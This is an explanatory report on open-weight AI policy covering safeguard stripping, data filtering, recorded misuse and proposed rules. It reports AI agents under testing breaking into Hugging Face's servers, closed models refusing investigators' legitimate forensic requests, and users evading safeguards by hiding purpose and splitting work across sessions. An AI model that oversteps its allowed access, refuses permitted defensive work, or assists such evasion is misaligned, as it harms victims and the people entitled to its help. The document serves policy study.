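CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face hosts more than 8,000 models whose makers advertise that the refusals have been removed. Some researchers have therefore tried to keep dangerous subjects out of a model's training data, which should leave little for retraining to recover.

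For *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained small models from scratch, some of them on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. The models trained on filtered text knew much less about the subject, even after thousands of steps (single updates to the weights) of retraining on the removed material. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training.

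This is much better than researchers have managed with finished models. Some methods try to make a trained model forget a subject or resist relearning it. The review by Casper and colleagues reports that when other researchers attacked these methods, the best resisted only several hundred training steps. The methods that lasted longest also tended to damage the model's general knowledge. O'Brien is the review's second author, so its favourable view of his approach is not entirely independent, but it openly discusses the problems the approach leaves unsolved.

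O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still answer dangerous questions when given a textbook or paper containing the answer. Current models can search the web for such material. A filtered model may be worse at finding and judging sources, as an untrained person would be, but Casper and colleagues know of no tests of this in large models.

An attacker can also retrain the model for longer. Thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The remaining obstacle would be collecting the right texts, and nobody knows how hard that is.

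Results also depend on how developers filter their training data. OpenAI screened hazardous biology out of the data for gpt-oss and roughly halved its use of several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut this way, and the two did about equally well on biology. Casper and colleagues cannot say exactly why this filter failed where O'Brien's worked, because companies rarely disclose how much they removed. Stricter filtering also has a drawback. O'Brien's filter removed many harmless documents too, and a company that did the same might end up with a model less useful to medical researchers.

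Filtering is harder still for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Moonshot tried it with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing material related to cybersecurity from the training data but keeping general programming. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81.0 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the precautions, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It failed twice as often as that version but still did better than its predecessor.

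Nobody has independently verified those figures, and they do not show whether the reduction would survive retraining. Moonshot deserves some credit for accepting a weaker product. But its stated aim was to avoid advancing "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and a model can meet that standard and still be the best hacking tool criminals have ever been able to download. The same precautions may also make K3.1 Pro worse at helping a small company find flaws in its own software, a use Moonshot lists among the benefits of open weights.

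### Abusive images and criminal chatbots

The best-documented harm from open models is their use to make sexual images of children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such images and gets them taken down, reported in October 2023 that users of a single dark-web forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts examined about half of them and judged 2,978 to be criminal under British law. In 2025 the charity found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse, up from 13 in 2024. Casper and colleagues, citing the charity and other researchers, write that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making such material.

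This evidence is strong because the images circulate, so investigators can find and count them even though nobody was monitoring the computers that produced them. But it concerns image generators that often run on an ordinary laptop, and has little bearing on whether Moonshot should publish its next language model. Withholding future models would not remove the image generators that offenders already have.

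The record for open language models is much thinner. In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two chatbots that criminals used under the name WormGPT. One relied on Mistral's open-weight Mixtral and the other on Grok, which xAI then offered as a closed service. In July Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that sent requests to an open-weight Qwen model and ran the commands it got back. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to the Russian state hackers known as APT28.

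In August the security company ESET announced that it had found ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) built around OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model. The ransomware turned out to be a prototype from researchers at New York University. Because so few cases are on record, one such mistake noticeably changes how common misuse appears to be.

### What Anthropic found among its own customers

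Misuse of closed models has left far more detailed records. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used Claude throughout its campaigns against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. In another, criminals stole over a terabyte of data from a technology company. A third group, in northern Yemen, used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. The group's test launch apparently failed, and its members asked Claude for the reason within hours.

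Anthropic's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the Yemeni group's requests. The group hid the software's purpose and spread the work over many sessions so that no single conversation revealed it. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts, but by then the group had built a set of simulation tools that worked without Claude.

The same report, from September 2026, includes five cases in biology. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes the users as researchers doing advanced work that could help someone develop a biological weapon. According to McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, they got round Anthropic's regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. Some of the work may have been gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new abilities, such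 as spreading more easily.

These cases do not establish that anyone was making a weapon. Scientists study dangerous pathogens for good reasons, and a researcher in a country where Anthropic does not sell Claude has to hide his location even if his work is harmless, but he has less reason to hide what the work is for. The cases also involve people with scientific training. Hong and colleagues' trial left out such people, who may get much more from a model than beginners do.

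Apart from one case of illicit distillation, none of the misuse involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic cites the stronger safeguards on those models as a reason. The models had also been available for less of the period, so criminals had less time to try them.

### Why private misuse goes unrecorded

These records do not show that criminals prefer closed models, because misuse of closed models is easier to detect. Anthropic can examine its customers' requests, and Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. That figure covers every kind of violation, including use from a forbidden country, so it is not a count of dangerous people. Moonshot could not produce even a rough equivalent for the copies of K3 that run on other people's computers.

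Uneven detection can greatly distort incident records, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose criminals misuse closed models 1,000 times in a year, and the providers notice 600 of those cases. Criminals also misuse private copies of open models 3,000 times, but only 1 per cent of those cases are discovered, usually because someone seizes a computer or analyses a piece of malware. The records would contain 600 cases involving closed models and 30 involving open ones. Closed models would account for 95 per cent of recorded misuse but only 25 per cent of actual misuse.

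In one of Anthropic's cases, a researcher in China, whom the company links to military institutions, used Claude to build software for choosing which air defences to attack first. He also ran another model on his own network and connected the software to it. Anthropic presumably knows about the second model only because he mentioned it or left traces of it while using Claude. If he had used only the model on his own network, no AI company would have seen what he was doing.

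Companies' reports have other biases. Anthropic chose its most notable cases and says they are not typical. It also benefits commercially if readers conclude that models monitored by their provider are safer than models people can download. Closed providers also don't detect all misuse immediately. One group of criminals used a stolen password for an AI service for about three weeks, during which the group's activity would have looked like the legitimate customer's.

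Some use of open models can be detected. The Ukrainian team could identify the Qwen model because the malware sent its requests to a hosting service over the internet. Hosting services could look for misuse much as Anthropic does, if they chose to or the law required it. Careful attackers would then move to their own hardware. Few could afford to run a model the size of K3 that way, but the use of smaller models would remain hidden.

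### The Hugging Face investigation

Supporters of open weights say that defenders need them too, and their best example is an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's investigators wanted an AI model to help them analyse what the agents had left behind. CBS News reports that the safeguards on closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, blocked the requests because they looked like preparations for an attack. The investigators switched to an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to continue the work.

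The refusals were a predictable mistake, since an attacker and a victim may ask a model the same question about a piece of malicious code. A provider that tries to stop more attackers will usually turn away more defenders too. With GLM-5.2, the investigators could decide for themselves which requests to allow.

In this case the protection depended on an open release, at least while the closed models refused to help, so it belongs in an estimate of marginal risk. AISI had just found GLM-5.2 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking, and that ability, which worried AISI, was probably why the model was useful to Hugging Face.

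This is only one case, and nobody knows how much longer the investigation would have taken without GLM-5.2. Hugging Face employs many AI specialists, and a hospital with two computer technicians could not have switched models so easily. Closed providers could fix much of the problem by approving security teams in advance, as Anthropic does for Mythos. But approval takes time that a company under attack may not have, and some companies that deserve approval will not get it.

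The incident also counts against the idea that keeping weights private keeps a model under control, because the intruders were agents from a developer that keeps its weights private, running in tests the developer had set up.

### How the tests and records fit together

The attackers in Anthropic's report used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks and Opus 4.5 on a longer attack. Together, these findings are more worrying than either alone, because some of the people Anthropic banned could probably carry on with a downloaded model, if they can run one that large. Few attacks with open models have been recorded, but this is unlikely to be because the models are incapable. Attackers may still prefer better closed models while it is easy to open another account, or they may already have switched without anyone noticing.

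In biology, Hong and colleagues found little benefit from AI in a trial of novices using models from mid-2025, while Anthropic found cases serious enough to report to the public among trained researchers using later models. The differences in users and models may explain why these findings seem to conflict. Anthropic says its 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but it no longer says this about its current models. A new trial with trained biologists and a 2026 open-weight model would be more informative than either source, though it would need tight security and a harmless virus.

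Neither the tests nor the incident records measure how many attacks open models have prevented. If a small firm uses GLM-5.2 to find a flaw and repairs it, no break-in follows and nobody writes a report. AISI and CAISI tested how well models attack a network, not how well they help people defend one. Hong and colleagues' design would suit the question of whether open models prevent attacks. Researchers could take a few hundred clinics or small firms, give a randomly chosen half an open model and help running it, and six months later hire professional testers to try to break into all of them.

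## What official reviews concluded and which rules are proposed

In 2024, American officials were asking whether companies should publish the weights of powerful models. By late 2026, Congress was more concerned about Americans relying on Chinese models. Scientists advising governments have asked for agreed limits on risk, but nobody has set them.

### The NTIA report of 2024

In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden told the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) collected more than 300 public comments and published its conclusions in July 2024. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions later.

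NTIA therefore advised the government to monitor the risks. Officials would collect evidence about what models can do, compare it with warning signs chosen in advance, and intervene if necessary, for example by limiting access to some models. They would assess marginal risk, much as Kapoor and colleagues had proposed.

Few good studies of marginal risk existed in 2024, so this advice depended on NTIA's judgement that it was safe to wait. President Trump cancelled the executive order in January 2025, but government testing continued. American and British officials examined Kimi K3 just before Moonshot published its weights. However, Tse and colleagues write that nobody has set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. Officials can measure how well a new model breaks into a simulated network, but they have not agreed on a score at which they would act.

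### Two scientific panels

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led more than 100 experts in writing the International AI Safety Report 2026, which summarises research for governments and does not recommend policies. According to Tse and colleagues, the experts concluded that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk. They also warned that small increases in risk can add up over many releases, even if each one looks acceptable by itself. The first conclusion is a judgement, because benefits such as a new research paper and harms such as a break-in at a hospital have no common unit.

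Two publications drew opposite lessons from the report's previous edition, from January 2025. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found in it a broad consensus that future models would very probably give significant help to motivated people with average expertise, including in creating pathogens. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) cites the same edition to show that the real-world effect on biological attacks was unclear and that experts disagreed about several other dangers. Both readings can be right, because a forecast of what future models will be able to do doesn't show how much harm will follow.

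A United Nations panel of 40 experts published a preliminary report in July 2026. Tse and colleagues report that the panel called shared risk thresholds urgently necessary. Scientists can estimate how much a model raises the chance of an attack, but the choice of threshold also depends on how much risk people will accept for the benefits.

### The House committees on Chinese models

The November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China examines the narrower question of what happens when American companies build on Chinese models. The committees used documents and briefings from companies, public and government research, and classified briefings that outsiders cannot check.

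The committees write that in September an American frontier developer, which they do not name, found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks on software about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees add that someone could strip the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The developer competes with Zhipu, so its finding needs independent support. The committees also cite the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which called the model the most capable open-weight model yet at hacking. NIST's assessment supports the concern but doesn't show that the model equals Mythos Preview at hacking.

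They also describe break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This case is more serious than most on record for open language models. It is relevant to the release of weights only if the attacker ran a private copy, because DeepSeek also offers an API and can close a customer's account.

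The Manhattan Institute collects evidence of other weaknesses in Chinese models. In 2025 CAISI, part of NIST, found that when testers used common tricks, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, while American models complied with 8 per cent. It also found that agents built on DeepSeek models were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow an attacker's instructions instead of their user's. The consulting firm Booz Allen reported in June 2026 that three of four Chinese coding models wrote less secure code when told that the user worked for the American government.

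These weaknesses do not come from publishing weights, since OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model. There is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a hidden flaw in a model, and DeepSeek may just have spent less on safety.

The committees made 12 recommendations. Yeni Şafak reports that the recommendations would ban Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop organisations from spending federal cybersecurity grants on them. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) adds that the committees want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. As described, the bans would allow a start-up to sell a shopping assistant built on Qwen but not to use Qwen in its work on a federal contract.

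The committees also want the government to help American developers publish competitive open-weight models by offering them public computing, shared testing and federal customers. This would reduce dependence on China, but it would not remove the danger of misuse, because someone could strip the safeguards from an American model as cheaply as from Zhipu's. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues for a similar national effort, but one focused on safer models.

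### The dispute over distillation

Developers often distil their own large models into smaller ones. The political dispute is about doing this to another company's model without permission.

If a developer collected 10 million answers from a rival's model, each 2,000 tokens long, it would pay the rival $300,000 for the 20 billion tokens at $15 per million. The developer would still have to train its own model, but it would become a stronger competitor by using worked examples that may have taken the rival years of research to make possible.

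The committees say federal investigators found major Chinese developers doing this through fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which disguise where requests come from. *China Gets Restricted AI Chips Via Smuggling, House Panel Says* (Pearson, 2026) reports that the House Select Committee on China had already accused China of "industrial-scale fraud" in April. The National Security Agency and other agencies issued a similar warning in September.

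Amodei wants the government to act against distillation on this scale, whereas the signatories of the July letter want it to protect the technique. The committees propose penalising illicit distillation and giving American developers "lawful access" to frontier models for training. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, likes the lawful access proposal and expects OpenAI and Anthropic to lobby hard against it. If the government made them sell their models' answers to competitors at the ordinary price, they would have less reason to fund the next frontier model. A higher licence fee could make up some of the loss, but small developers might not be able to afford it.

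Penalties also come too late to withdraw a model. If a court found that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable to make Kimi K3, everyone who had downloaded K3 would still have it. Congress could forbid American companies to use it, but the ban would mostly hurt start-ups that had no part in the distillation.

The committees believe much of China's apparent progress depends on distillation. If they are right and American developers block it, China's capability lag should grow over the following year. If the lag stays the same despite the block, Chinese developers' own research probably matters more than the committees think.

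### The EU AI Act

The European Union has the most detailed binding rules. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to prepare technical documents about each model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Those who publish weights under a free and open-source licence don't have to prepare the technical documents but must still meet the other two requirements.

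This exemption does not apply to models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model does so if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of training effort is:

operations = 6 × weights used per token × tokens of training text

Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, so a model of its design would reach the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025, so a frontier open-weight model will very probably count as a systemic risk. The developer must then test the model, reduce any dangers found, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

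A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. Özcan and colleagues note that, because published weights are hard to monitor, the code puts more emphasis on safeguards before release and on warning later users about risks. By July 2025, when they were writing, the French developer Mistral had reportedly committed to the code.

These rules place little burden on small developers who adapt a model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on its developer's duties only after using more than a third of the computing power that the original training took. For a model trained on 16 trillion tokens, that would mean retraining it on more than 5 trillion. Under the same guidelines, a licence with special terms for the largest commercial users is not open enough for the exemption. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro would therefore probably not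 qualify even if it were much smaller.

AI Frontiers objects that developers near the frontier who cross a threshold of this kind abruptly face standards based mostly on closed models, which are easier to control after release. Özcan and colleagues worry instead that open models might receive less scrutiny than closed models of similar ability.

The Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the European market, including Chinese developers. The Commission can fine a company that has European customers, but it has less power over one that only posts a model file on a website. The Commission can also order a model off the market, although this would not delete existing copies.

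### American rules after the November elections

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, sponsored by Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, advanced in the House in early September 2026. It would promote qualified American open models and require regular public announcements about the risks of models from "foreign adversaries". *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls this a double standard. The objection to the warnings has some merit, because American open-weight models can also have weak safeguards. But as the editorial describes the bill, the warnings would not stop anyone from downloading a Chinese model.

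Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new Congress meets in January 2027, and bills that have not become law by then lapse. Unless Evans's bill becomes law first, a supporter would have to reintroduce it in a House that his party no longer controls.

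The FRONTIER Act could affect open releases more directly. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in July. It would require developers of frontier models to disclose details about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept independent reviews, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Companies that only use other people's models would have the lightest duties. The original package would also have overridden for three years state laws on how developers build models.

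Lau and colleagues say Trahan is now rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws, and may proceed without Obernolte. If the reviews cover models that developers intend to publish, the most important detail will be whether the reviews happen before release, because nobody can recall published weights.

Some restrictions are already in force. Mint reports that an order made public in October bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in data centres abroad. Congress is considering a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China. None of these measures prevents American start-ups from using Chinese models, but the chip rules could leave them with fewer new ones to choose from.

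### China's policy

China's government encourages open release. The House committees quote an instruction from the State Council, the country's cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". China's main rules for generative AI, in force since 2023, apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that these rules dealt mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with testing for dangerous abilities.

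TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, has since addressed open models in its AI Safety Governance Framework. Tse and colleagues report that the committee asks developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn people who download a model about its risks, and state which uses they prohibit. Such prohibitions are hard to enforce. Meta banned military use of its Llama models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

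Running a Chinese model on an American computer puts it beyond the Chinese authorities' direct control, but its training still affects its answers. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party claims as American models did, even in English and when run from downloaded weights. The Chinese government could also stop supporting open release, and Alibaba and Moonshot might then have to keep their next models private, regardless of American law.

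### Release in tiers

Özcan and colleagues, who work at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, want developers to open each model only as far as they can show to be safe. The procedure has three stages:

1. Government safety institutes, working with specialists in fields such as biology, define specific threats, tests and thresholds.
2. The developer tests its model and presents the evidence that it is safe enough to release.
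3. The result determines who gets the weights.

Anyone could download a model below the thresholds. If a model exceeded them but had clear scientific value, only approved researchers could download it, much as researchers now need approval to use genetic data from UK Biobank. Others might run experiments on the model in a sandbox that kept them from copying its weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these arrangements.

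The best objection is that one leak turns a restricted release into an open one. Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted the weights online about a week later. If each recipient had a 1 per cent chance of leaking a model, the chance of a leak would be 18 per cent with 20 recipients and 99 per cent with 500. Özcan and colleagues can reply that a sandbox avoids handing over the weights, and that even a leaky system gives defenders some time. But a sandbox has some of the drawbacks of an API, because whoever runs it can refuse an experiment or shut it down.

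### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

Tse and colleagues leave the decision to the developer. Under their framework, the developer considers where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what a skilled attacker could make it do, and how well society could cope. To find out what an attacker could do, the developer attacks its own model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It then assigns the model to one of three zones.

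A green-zone model is acceptable even with its safeguards removed, so the developer publishes the weights. If a model is in the yellow zone, the developer releases it in stages, restricts who can download it, or offers only an API while testing continues. If it is in the red zone, the developer suspends the release. A model can change zones as defences improve. For example, one that finds flaws in hospital software might move from yellow to green once hospitals have fixed them.

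Z.AI (Zhipu) released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Selected security firms tested the model first. Z.AI then gave more users access, including through an API, and published the weights after finishing its safety tests.

GLM-5.3 also illustrates the main objection, that a company has to judge a product it wants to release. A month later, the House committees compared a model, probably GLM-5.3, with Mythos Preview. If that comparison is fair, Z.AI published a model with abilities that Anthropic had thought too dangerous to sell freely. The framework recommends outside audits, most strongly for models that surpass the best closed ones. Few open-weight models would fall into that group, because they nearly always trail the best closed models by several months.

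Defenders of the framework can answer that a Chinese company helped write it and seems to follow at least part of it, which may prevent more harm than a stricter American rule the company could ignore. Z.AI may also have given security firms time to prepare, though mainly the firms it selected would have benefited.

### Antitrust protection in return for releases

Leading American AI companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust lawsuits when they cooperate against security threats, including distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes offering companies this protection in exchange for a promise to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

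The schedule is meant to let start-ups plan around new open models, as they do around new versions of an operating system. American companies release open models irregularly, so a start-up cannot know whether the one it builds on will ever have a successor.

The difficulty is finding a model that is good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and not too costly to give away. Suppose the best Chinese open-weight model trails the closed frontier by four months. If an American company published each of its best models a year after first selling it, the open version would be about eight months behind the Chinese one. Publishing after three months would make it competitive but leave the company little time to recover its training costs and outsiders little time to study the dangers.

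The Manhattan Institute thinks some models are suitable but concedes that the range is narrow. Many businesses do not need the best model and might accept an older American one with dependable updates. Cooperation between the largest companies could still become a way to limit competition, so Congress would have to define carefully which subjects they may cooperate on.

### Openness by default

An August 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers argues that governments should allow powerful open models unless they have good evidence of an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures cannot reduce. Those measures include fixing vulnerable software and controlling the ingredients of weapons. The commentary adds that, if necessary, governments could also require developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with a body such as CAISI, and explain their decision to publish.

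Özcan and colleagues warn against waiting for clear harm before acting, because convincing evidence may arrive only after people have downloaded the model. AI Frontiers replies that caution has drawbacks too, because it could leave workers and small businesses dependent on a few companies, and that early evaluations would give governments some warning.

That reply was stronger in 2025. The commentary said that even the best models gave malicious users only negligible advantages. That claim is hard to maintain for hacking after the 2026 tests, so the commentary's standard could now justify some restrictions that it did not justify then. But the commentary does not say how much evidence would be enough, so two governments could apply the standard to the same model and reach opposite decisions.

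### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Who decides | What a small developer could download | Does it bind developers abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Özcan and colleagues | Safety institutes set thresholds; developers show they meet them | Models below the thresholds at once; others only with approval | Only if their governments adopt it |
| Tse and colleagues | The developer | Green models at once; some yellow ones later; red ones not at all | No, it is voluntary everywhere |
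| Manhattan Institute | Companies choose to take part; independent evaluators clear each model | American models on a schedule; Chinese ones as now | No |
| AI Frontiers | The developer, unless the government shows unacceptable risk | Nearly everything, perhaps after an outside evaluation | No |

The proposals would treat Kimi K3.1 Pro very differently. Under the tiered system, a small developer might have to wait for an institute's tests and could be refused. Under the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework, Moonshot would choose the zone. The Manhattan Institute's plan would not affect the release, since Moonshot does not need American antitrust protection. Openness by default would let anyone download the model unless a government had good evidence against it, and even then the government could stop only people and companies within its reach.

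None of the proposals lets one country control what developers elsewhere publish. Tse and colleagues point out that model download sites and the companies that run models are among the few places left to apply controls. An American rule could make Hugging Face remove a model, but people could still find it on ModelScope, Alibaba's equivalent. A rule for American hosting companies would affect small developers more, because few of them have the roughly twenty chips needed to run K3.1 Pro themselves, while well-funded attackers could buy or rent the hardware elsewhere.
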